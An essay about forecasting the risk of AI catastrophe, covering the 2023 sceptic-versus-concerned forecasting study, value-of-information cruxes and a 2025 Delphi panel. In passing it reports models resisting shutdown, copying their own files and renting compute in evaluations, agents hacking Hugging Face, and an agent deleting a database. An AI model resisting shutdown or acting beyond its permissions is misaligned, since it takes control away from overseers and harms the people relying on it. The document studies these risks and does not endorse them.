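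They disagreed just as much about what goals an advanced system would have. The sceptics argued that an AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which require killing anybody. It might be indifferent to people and pursue pure mathematics, for example. Several expected a system trained on human data to pick up human values. The concerned group answered with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and ways to avoid being switched off. An AI might then kill people because they were in the way, or as a side effect of using up resources they need to survive. Stella pointed out that a person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like it. A model trained on human data might likewise imitate people in training but behave quite differently in new situations.

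Sceptics also argued that killing everyone would be difficult in practice. As in 2022, they pointed to remote places such as Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in Arctic Canada reachable only by air or sea. The concerned participants thought an AI far cleverer than humans would find methods that humans can't, perhaps after years of economic growth had left few places remote.

However, doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors can't be the main source of the disagreement. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require killing people in places as remote as Iqaluit. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. This roughly thirtyfold difference is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, so doubts about killing the last survivors explain some of the gap.

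The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI risk. Sceptics compared humanity to an immune system, which responds more strongly as a threat grows, and thought governments would regulate AI once it began to do harm. The concerned group cited society's poor record on climate change and nuclear weapons, and expected competition to reward the less cautious companies. James, a sceptic, noticed that low forecasts like his relied partly on worried researchers continuing to worry and doing the work that would keep everyone safe. Credences about society's response were also the only ones that had clearly moved during the study, after governments and the public began to react.

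### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of these disputes came from more general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics reasoned that large changes usually take a long time, so they saw human extinction within 77 years as an extraordinary claim. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. They thought it was more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent.

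Each side could present its view as caution about long chains of events. Teshi, a concerned participant, called assuming a good outcome unless something intervenes "default-success" and assuming a bad one "default-failure". If a sceptic thinks catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is 0.16%. If a concerned forecaster thinks survival requires four things to go right, each with a 95% chance given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is about 19%. Both calculations are valid, and the results are close to the two groups' final medians. Most of the disagreement comes from which outcome each side assumes by default.

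The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake listed earlier predictions of disaster that had seemed well reasoned, including the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug, and argued that the world is too complex for such reasoning to work. Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, it is strange to be 99.9% sure that people will survive it. This is a fair objection to very low forecasts, but it doesn't justify any particular high one. Blake could answer that humanity has already survived many surprises, though Wesley could reply that none of them involved something smarter than humans.

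Evidence can sometimes change starting points like these. One concerned participant had relied on the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction, found evidence that this record was less bleak than expected, and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%. But most of the other 21 participants heard arguments and hardly any new facts during the eight weeks of discussion.

The worldview explanation is still an interpretation of forum posts and calls, since the organisers didn't measure general outlook separately. People may instead distrust long arguments because they already doubt the conclusion. A good test, which Rosenberg and colleagues propose as future work, is whether the same people divide in the same way over subjects unrelated to AI. Many of the sceptics said that a real AI system doing something dangerous would move them more than another argument. The participants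 spent much of the eight weeks trying to agree on which events before 2030 would count.

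## How much new evidence could close the gap

The participants and organisers of the 2023 study came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers picked around 11, turned them into precise questions and asked everyone to spend up to ten minutes on each. This produced 33 quick questions. The organisers also wrote four longer questions, three of them refined versions of quick ones, and asked for about an hour's work on each. All but one of the 37 questions would have an answer by about 2030.

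For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their credence in an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organisers then calculated the credence each person should have if it didn't happen, since the average of the two credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the person's current credence. For example, someone with a current credence of 10% who gives a crux a 50% chance, and would move to 15% if it happened, should move to 5% if it didn't.

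### Measuring what a crux is worth

A question makes a poor crux if the answer wouldn't change anyone's mind, but also if everyone is already sure of the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ranked questions by Value of Information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The calculation starts from a measure of the distance between two credences, p and q:

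D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is how much better a forecaster can expect to score by saying p instead of q, if p is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The Value of Information is the average distance a person expects to move:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the credence in catastrophe if the crux happens. A crux question has zero value if its answer would not change the credence in catastrophe. In the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic, Eve, gave a 15% chance to a set of damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks and a 3% chance to catastrophe whether or not they happened, so the question of whether they will happen has zero value for her.

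The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Its value is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. The sceptic is already almost certain, so even an excellent question gets a tiny score. To compare the two groups, the organisers divided each person's VOI by that person's maximum and called the result "percent of maximum". *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project at the same institute, confirms that this percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

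Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two imaginary people who each think their crux is 20% likely.

| | Credence now | If the crux happens | If it doesn't | VOI | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.0127 | 0.244 | 5.2% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 0.0243 | 9.5% |

Both sets of credences average back to their starting points: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%, and 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is 1%. The concerned person's crux removes only about a twentieth of their uncertainty, even though its two answers lead to credences almost five times apart. This is mostly because the answer that would change their credence more is the unlikely one.

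The organisers chose these numbers to match what they found. For each participant's own best question, the median share was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the largest of 37 rough guesses tends to be too large by chance. No single question resolving by 2030 had a group median above 2.5% for the concerned or 1.2% for the sceptics.

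### Measuring agreement

A question can teach two people a great deal and leave them further apart. For this the organisers used a second measure, Value of Discrimination. They define the disagreement between credences a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to:

Disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

The disagreement between two people is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of their odds ratio, so it reflects convergence in both probability and log odds. The Value of Discrimination of a crux is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. It is positive if the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement and negative if the answer is expected to increase it.

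The calculation requires a single probability for the crux, but the two people usually assign different ones. The organisers used a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds, and this choice affects the result a good deal.

In principle, the answer to one question could resolve nearly all of a disagreement about risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would revise their estimates to 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and to under 1% if it doesn't. Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. They disagree only about the growth, so by 2030 they will agree about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that answering this question would achieve 99.3% of the maximum possible reduction in disagreement.

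The real participants differed from Alice and Bob. The organisers asked them whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the concerned group's median was 43% against the sceptics' 2%. Every sceptic's figure was below the lowest in the concerned group. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase the disagreement by about 5%.

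### Can AI copy itself and avoid being switched off?

The best shared crux was about tests of AI models. It asked whether METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models could do three things:

- make detailed, workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human help;
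- obtain the resources they need to run and replicate;
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators had to demonstrate these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. They could set their own standard for what counts as effective.

The organisers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs. For 49 of these pairs, the quick or the longer version of this question was the one that would reduce their disagreement most. The next best question came top for only seven. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group:

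| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the compromise was about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap should fall by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. However, 5.35% is the fall in their combined measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied that percentage to the gap in points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7, so resolving the best shared crux in the study should narrow the 23-point gap by roughly one point.

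Even that point depends on the compromise. The expected gap afterwards is still 22.7 by Yael's probabilities, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake's estimate hardly changes. It is about 20.9 by Blake's probabilities. The pair are expected to converge because Blake expects the evidence to make Yael less worried, and the calculation assumes that Blake is partly right.

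The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. In both cases, most of the expected convergence would come from the concerned group lowering its estimates slightly after more than seven years without alarming findings.

Participants on the same side also interpreted the question differently. James, a sceptic, wasn't impressed by a model that could do all three things "only barely", and expected a positive finding to make people work harder on safety. Zoe and Wesley, in the concerned group, would be somewhat reassured by such a finding, because it would show that evaluators were catching the problem in time. The answer would therefore widen the disagreement between some pairs.

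Since 2023, evaluators have seen models carry out many of the separate steps in test environments, such as renting computing power and copying model files, and some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These results make a positive answer look more likely than most of the sceptics thought, but they don't meet the criteria, which require an evaluator to find all three abilities under realistic conditions. No evaluator appears to have announced such a finding by December 2026, so the question is probably still open, with four years left.

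Incidents outside the laboratory don't settle the question either. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that AI can do damage nobody asked for, but not that it can survive an attempt to switch it off. LeCun dismissed the episode, which suggests that skeptics might also dismiss a positive finding from an evaluator. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen that people who think AI is safe would imagine an innocuous way for a question to come out "yes", while people who think it is dangerous would imagine a frightening one.

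### The limits on changing one's mind

It isn't surprising that the sceptics expected to move so little, given how low they started. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to ever being above 1%. If they did, their average future credence would be more than 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, even if it fell to zero in every other case, and their credence today should equal that average. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to reaching 0.1%.

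The same rule constrains the concerned group much less. Someone at 20% could consistently give a chance of about 81% to ending up at 1% or below, but only if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. Given their 2023 estimates, both groups could therefore think it likely that they would eventually agree on a low figure, but they couldn't both think this about a high one.

This limits what people can expect, but a sceptic could still change their mind completely if the evidence turns out to be bad enough. Each side can also expect the other to move. Suppose a sceptic gives the evaluators' finding a 1% chance and would raise their credence from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A concerned participant who thinks the finding is 25% likely should expect this sceptic's credence to roughly triple on average. The organisers repeated their calculation using the concerned group's probabilities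 for the cruxes and the sceptics' reactions to them. For the evaluation question, the median value was about 120 times what the sceptics expected. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such differences are opportunities for bets.

Bayes' theorem also limits how much new evidence can close the gap, because evidence that both sides interpret the same way leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged. The table shows how shared evidence of different strengths would change the study's final medians of 0.12% and 20%.

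| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring) | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 58 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

In every row, the concerned person's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's. Alarming evidence widens the gap in percentage points until the likelihood ratio reaches about 58. After that, the concerned person's probability has almost no room left to rise, and the sceptic's begins to catch up. It would take three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, to bring the sceptic to about even odds, and by then the concerned person would be almost certain.

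Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in percentage points much more easily than alarming evidence does. One reassuring piece of evidence, as strong as the alarming one in the third row, would bring the two within 2.4 percentage points of each other. I would still hesitate to call that agreement, because one would put the risk 200 times as high as the other.

The two sides' odds converge only if the sceptic finds the same evidence more alarming than the other side does. The median sceptic's reaction to the evaluators' finding implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, and Yael's implies about 1.5. This difference can be perfectly reasonable. Yael thinks AI might well acquire these abilities even in a future where people survive, so seeing them isn't very informative. A sceptic who expects such abilities almost only in futures that end badly should react far more strongly. After a positive finding,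 Yael's odds would be about 43 times the median sceptic's, down from nearly 300, although the gap between them in percentage points would grow.

None of the events in the study would have brought the median sceptic anywhere near the concerned group. The worst was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, in which the first killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, killed at least 100,000 or did $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic gave these disasters a 0.25% chance of happening, and would have raised their estimate of the risk from AI to only 1.3% if they did.

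Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than one alone, but we can't just add up their percentages, because the events are related. For example, a model that can evade shutdown is probably also better at writing AI software. The organisers didn't ask about combinations. The Forecasting Research Institute also argues that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have a single question that would close the gap, since if they had one, they would already disagree less. This isn't true in general, because two people can, like Alice and Bob, have such a question and disagree only about its answer. It does seem to be true of these participants, who disagreed about both the answers and what the answers would mean.

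Participants also may not have known how they would react. In ten-minute forecasts, concerned participants said the two disasters would raise their forecasts to a median of 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below where the group started. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but during the same two months several of them lowered their forecasts because politicians had started to take an interest.

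### Why each side wanted different evidence

The two groups had almost no top cruxes in common. These are the medians for five of the most telling questions, all about events by 2030:

| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: credence if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: credence if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
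| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

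(Each number is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't average out as one person's would.)

New evidence changes people's minds most when it bears on a step in the argument they are unsure of. The concerned group mostly took it for granted that a hostile superintelligence could find a way to kill everyone, so a new weapon would have changed their views little. They were unsure whether anyone would work out how to make AI safe, and a theoretical solution would have lowered their estimate of the risk to 2%. The sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would want to, so they would have learned from progress in lethal technology or from an AI caught seeking power. They would also have learned something if a developer had to disable an expensive system because it was, for example, taking over bank accounts or manipulating people.

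Similarly, a solution to alignment doesn't change sceptics' minds, because it matters little to people who don't expect the danger to arise. Sceptics who trusted observation over theory had a further reason to ignore it, since the question was about a solution in principle, judged by experts the concerned group would choose.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that a more basic difficulty may be that people divide up a problem using different concepts. One person might use a general idea of how competent institutions are to answer a dozen questions, while another treats each question separately. A question that captures what the first person is unsure about may then be a minor detail to the second.

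The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this meant whether five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. One of the five was Paul Christiano, whose warnings in November 2026 don't suggest that he has done so. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would have ignored such a change. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and would want to know their reasons first. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, this one was most likely to drive the groups apart. The concerned group would have moved much more if superforecasters changed their minds than the sceptics would if alignment researchers did, but both groups put far more trust in people like themselves.

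Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' views as evidence, reasoning that if people who reason well have changed their minds by 2030, something convincing must have happened. That is sensible, but it makes a rather uninformative crux, because it shows whom a participant would believe without showing what could persuade those people.

### Looking for better questions

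The 2023 study may have missed the best cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues had been working on a more systematic way to find them since May 2022, and the study's organisers drew on some of their early ideas. McCaslin's team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then described a path of events leading towards it, usually at three dates. Each event had to be at least 10% likely at that point in the path and had to raise the interviewee's estimate a lot. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the probability of extinction changes if an event happens.

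The researchers turned these interviews into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters to assess them. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

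The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and society would fail to respond effectively. Its answer would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average. The best question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether people would lose basic freedoms to automated systems. Examples include AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. No popular question would remove as much as 0.3% of the uncertainty.

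Careful interviewing produces much better questions than choosing them by popularity, and it brought up subjects that the platforms had neglected, such as alignment and concrete harms from AI. But the better questions still leave more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty in place. The comparison is also based on just eight people, most of them sceptical, who made some forecasts in under a minute. It measured how much each of them would learn, and a concerned expert would not necessarily learn the same thing. When the researchers looked at the two groups separately, they found weak signs of the familiar split, with superforecasters preferring questions about concrete harm and experts more interested in alignment and advanced capabilities.

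In August 2024 the institute opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Participants can also use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast extinction assuming that each indicator does or doesn't happen. These forecasts give them a dated record of how they expected to change their minds, which they can compare with what they actually do once the outcomes are known.

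## The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study with 272 AI experts between September and November 2025. Participants in a Delphi study usually never meet, whereas the two sides in the 2023 study talked to each other for two months. The experts agreed fairly well about who would be hurt if AI went wrong and who should prevent it, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

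### How the method works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and further rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. The highest answer went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the answers had also become more accurate.

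The experiment stayed unpublished for a decade. In their abstract, Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave their aim as the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. A typical study since then goes like this:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone, often with reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, for example by giving the median and the range that contains the middle half, and remove the names from the reasons.
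3. The experts read the summary and answer again.
4. After a few rounds, the organisers report the final median or the whole spread of answers as the view of the group.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained the purpose of each part of the design. Anonymity keeps forceful people from dominating. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that has more to do with the group's social life than with the problem. Because the organisers calculate the group's answer, nobody has to pretend to agree with it, and answers may still differ widely at the end.

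However, some versions of the Delphi method push people towards the middle. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes one in which the organisers invited anyone outside the middle half of the answers to defend their estimate or reconsider it. People near the median were not asked to defend theirs, even if they were wrong.

### Why answers converge

Dalkey tested the method on questions with known answers. The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, who estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. After they saw the median and the middle range, their answers moved much closer together. The group's median became more accurate more often than not, but the gain was small. In one experiment with 20 questions, a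 round of feedback improved the median on eight, worsened it on four and left it unchanged on eight.

The convergence has two obvious explanations. People who know a lot might hold firm while those who were guessing move towards them, which should improve the median. Or everyone might drift towards the majority regardless of who knows what. Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers depended both on how far their first answer was from the group's median and on how far it was from the truth, which suggests that both were happening.

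Rowe, Wright and McColl found the same mixture in an experiment published in 2005. Participants whose first forecasts were better changed them least, and accuracy improved over the rounds. But majorities also strongly influenced minorities, even when the majority was wrong. Participants' confidence was unrelated to how much they changed their forecasts.

On balance, Delphi seems to help a little. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured procedures, and the laboratory versions differed considerably from the method Dalkey and Helmer conceived. Some critics were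 much harsher, including Sackman (1974), who called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication.

A group can converge without learning anything. Suppose the true answer to a question is 1,500, and five people guess 100, 200, 400, 1,600 and 6,400. After seeing the median of 400, each person moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, so their new answers are 200, 283, 400, 800 and 1,600. The highest answer is now eight times the lowest, down from 64 times, but the median is still 400. The person who guessed 1,600 was nearly right and has moved to 800.

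Agreement is better evidence of accuracy before people see each other's answers than after, but it is still not very good evidence. Dalkey found that when a group's answers to a question were more spread out, the error of its median tended to be larger. The correlation was only 0.26, however, so spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. The errors were also larger than chance differences between people could explain, so members tended to be wrong in the same direction. Feedback does little to correct a shared mistake because everyone else's answers seem to confirm it.

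Dalkey could discover all this because he could look up the number of telephones in Africa, which organisers can't do for a future catastrophe.

### What the AI experts did

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They sent 826 direct invitations and also accepted nominations, including self-nominations. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) finished all three rounds, whereas only about half of the experts in the 2022 tournament stayed to the end. Nearly half of the Delphi participants who named an employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at leading AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists government policymakers and people who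 manage AI risk at financial firms.

The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud and environmental harm. It listed misalignment as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 125 claimed expertise in misalignment.

For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. These are the definitions for physical harm and financial loss:

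| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

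(Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion belong to no level. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.)

Asking for a whole distribution is better than asking for one rating, because two experts with different expectations might both answer 3 on a five-point scale. With a distribution, an expert who expects misaligned AI to cause a steady trickle of accidents can put most of their points on "substantial", while one who expects either nothing or a disaster can split their points between the two ends of the scale.

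The experts gave their first answers in September and could add reasons. In October and November, they saw the anonymous comments and histograms of the previous answers, and could revise their own answers. An AI-written summary appeared above the comments. For misalignment, it described a dispute between people who thought a disaster was unlikely but could happen very quickly and people who found the idea implausible with current kinds of AI, including some who said that AI has no goals of its own.

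One expert objected to that last argument. The expert argued that an AI agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task it set for itself is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whether or not its goals resemble a person's. This exchange clarifies what the word "goal" means, which a Delphi study can do well. But two people could agree on the meaning and still have very different views on whether such an agent will ever kill a million people.

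### The result for misalignment

The experts answered under two assumptions. Under "business as usual", governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the mean chances of a catastrophe by 2030 for misalignment and four other risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
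|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The 8-point fall for misalignment is the difference between the two scenarios and doesn't show that any expert changed their mind. The experts thought sensible precautions would roughly halve the risk, measured as odds. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those precautions short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests while another imagined an international treaty.

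None of these figures should be compared with a forecast of human extinction, because the thresholds were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. In the 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity, AI experts gave a median of 0.35% for 2030. The Delphi panel's 17% is about fifty times as high, but the thresholds are too different for the two figures to show how much experts' concern changed in three years.

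The 17% is also a mean, while the tournament figure is a median. The misalignment category doesn't include all the harm that misaligned AI might do. The "dangerous capabilities" category covers mass harm from AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the cause is criminals, misalignment or some other failure. An expert could reasonably count the same scenario under both categories, so adding the two figures would count some scenarios twice, and using only one may leave some out.

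Misalignment wasn't among the five risks with the highest average severity, but false information was, even though its mean chance of catastrophe was only 13%. The panel seems to have given relatively more weight to the extremes of severity for misalignment. One expert's comment helps explain why people might disagree. The expert expected many limited AI systems, each pursuing something narrow like profit or user engagement, to cause a lot of moderate damage, but wrote that the outcome with a single superintelligent system would be closer to all or nothing.

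### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, from AI developers to members of the public, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They counted the panel as agreeing if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.)

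By this standard, the experts agreed on a lot. They thought that AI users and the public were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern AI had most of the responsibility. Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

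Some of this contrast comes from the arithmetic of the rating scale. The median can be 5 only if about half of the experts or more chose 5, which is most of what the second condition requires, whereas the median can be 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3. The other condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within a point of 5. So the agreement at the extremes is probably genuine, but the difference in agreement between the extremes and the middle is smaller than the percentages suggest.

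People with very different views of AI risk can agree on these questions. The study defined vulnerability partly by how much a group would be harmed if the risk materialised. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at one in a million can still accept that it would badly harm the public, and that the company that built the system should have prevented it. We can therefore infer very little from the panel's consensus about whether its members' estimates of the chance of catastrophe had converged.

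Some experts dissented even on responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would leave everyone with blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues think more data wouldn't settle disputes like this, because the disputes are about who should be blamed.

### Where it didn't

The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity because they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions. They report that typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely a catastrophe is. Experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedent, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, than about risks like cybercrime, where past losses provide a starting point for estimates.

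The published intervals give a rough idea of how large the disagreement was. For dangerous capabilities, the mean chance of catastrophe under business as usual was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This may look like a panel in fair agreement, but the interval describes uncertainty about the mean. It gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever:

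standard error of the mean = standard deviation of the answers / √(number of experts)

The interval implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about 27 points, which is more than the mean of 21.5%. If only half answered, it was about 19 points. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread this wide around that mean requires many low answers and some very high ones.

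Saeri and colleagues report the final severity ratings but not how far they moved between rounds, so it is unclear from the published results whether the spread was even wider in September and whether the exchange reduced it. The comments show only that individual experts responded in different ways. One revised their severity ratings for competition between developers after reading that cutting corners on safety could lead to much worse disasters. Another wrote that they were keeping their second-round answer on environmental harm.

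The design may also have discouraged experts from changing their answers. In later rounds, the questionnaire came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. The researchers describe feedback in both later rounds, but the supplement labels its example of severity feedback as coming from the third round only. If experts first saw each other's severity ratings then, they had only one chance to react.

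The panel's estimates may be too high or too low for other reasons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't, and that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than people with good forecasting records. They didn't score the experts on questions with known answers. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve the remaining disagreements, but the 2023 study had tried something similar on much the same dispute, with little success.

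### A variant that keeps the disagreement

Some researchers prefer a version of Delphi called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which organisers don't aim for consensus. Experts first research a question and privately give estimates with uncertainty ranges. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to question the evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, usually with equal weights.

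The discussion is meant to remove disagreements caused by ambiguous wording or by facts that only some people knew. Any remaining disagreement is included in the result. Participants aren't rewarded for moving towards the group, though seeing the other estimates may still draw them towards it somewhat, an effect that Rowe, Wright and McColl found.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this protocol to estimate how much harm AI could do by helping attackers. They break a risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. For cyberattacks, the basic calculation is:

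expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The experts first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how it would change if an AI model reached a certain score on a test of its abilities. They give a most likely value and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from all the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the total damage.

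Suppose two experts agree that 20 groups of attackers each make five attempts a year and that each successful attack does $3 million of damage. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and the other at 40%, so they expect annual damage of $30 million and $120 million. They can see that they disagree only about the chance of success, so they know to discuss that estimate. Murray and colleagues count this as one of the main benefits of using numbers. With only the two totals, the experts might have argued about the number of attackers, even though they agreed on it.

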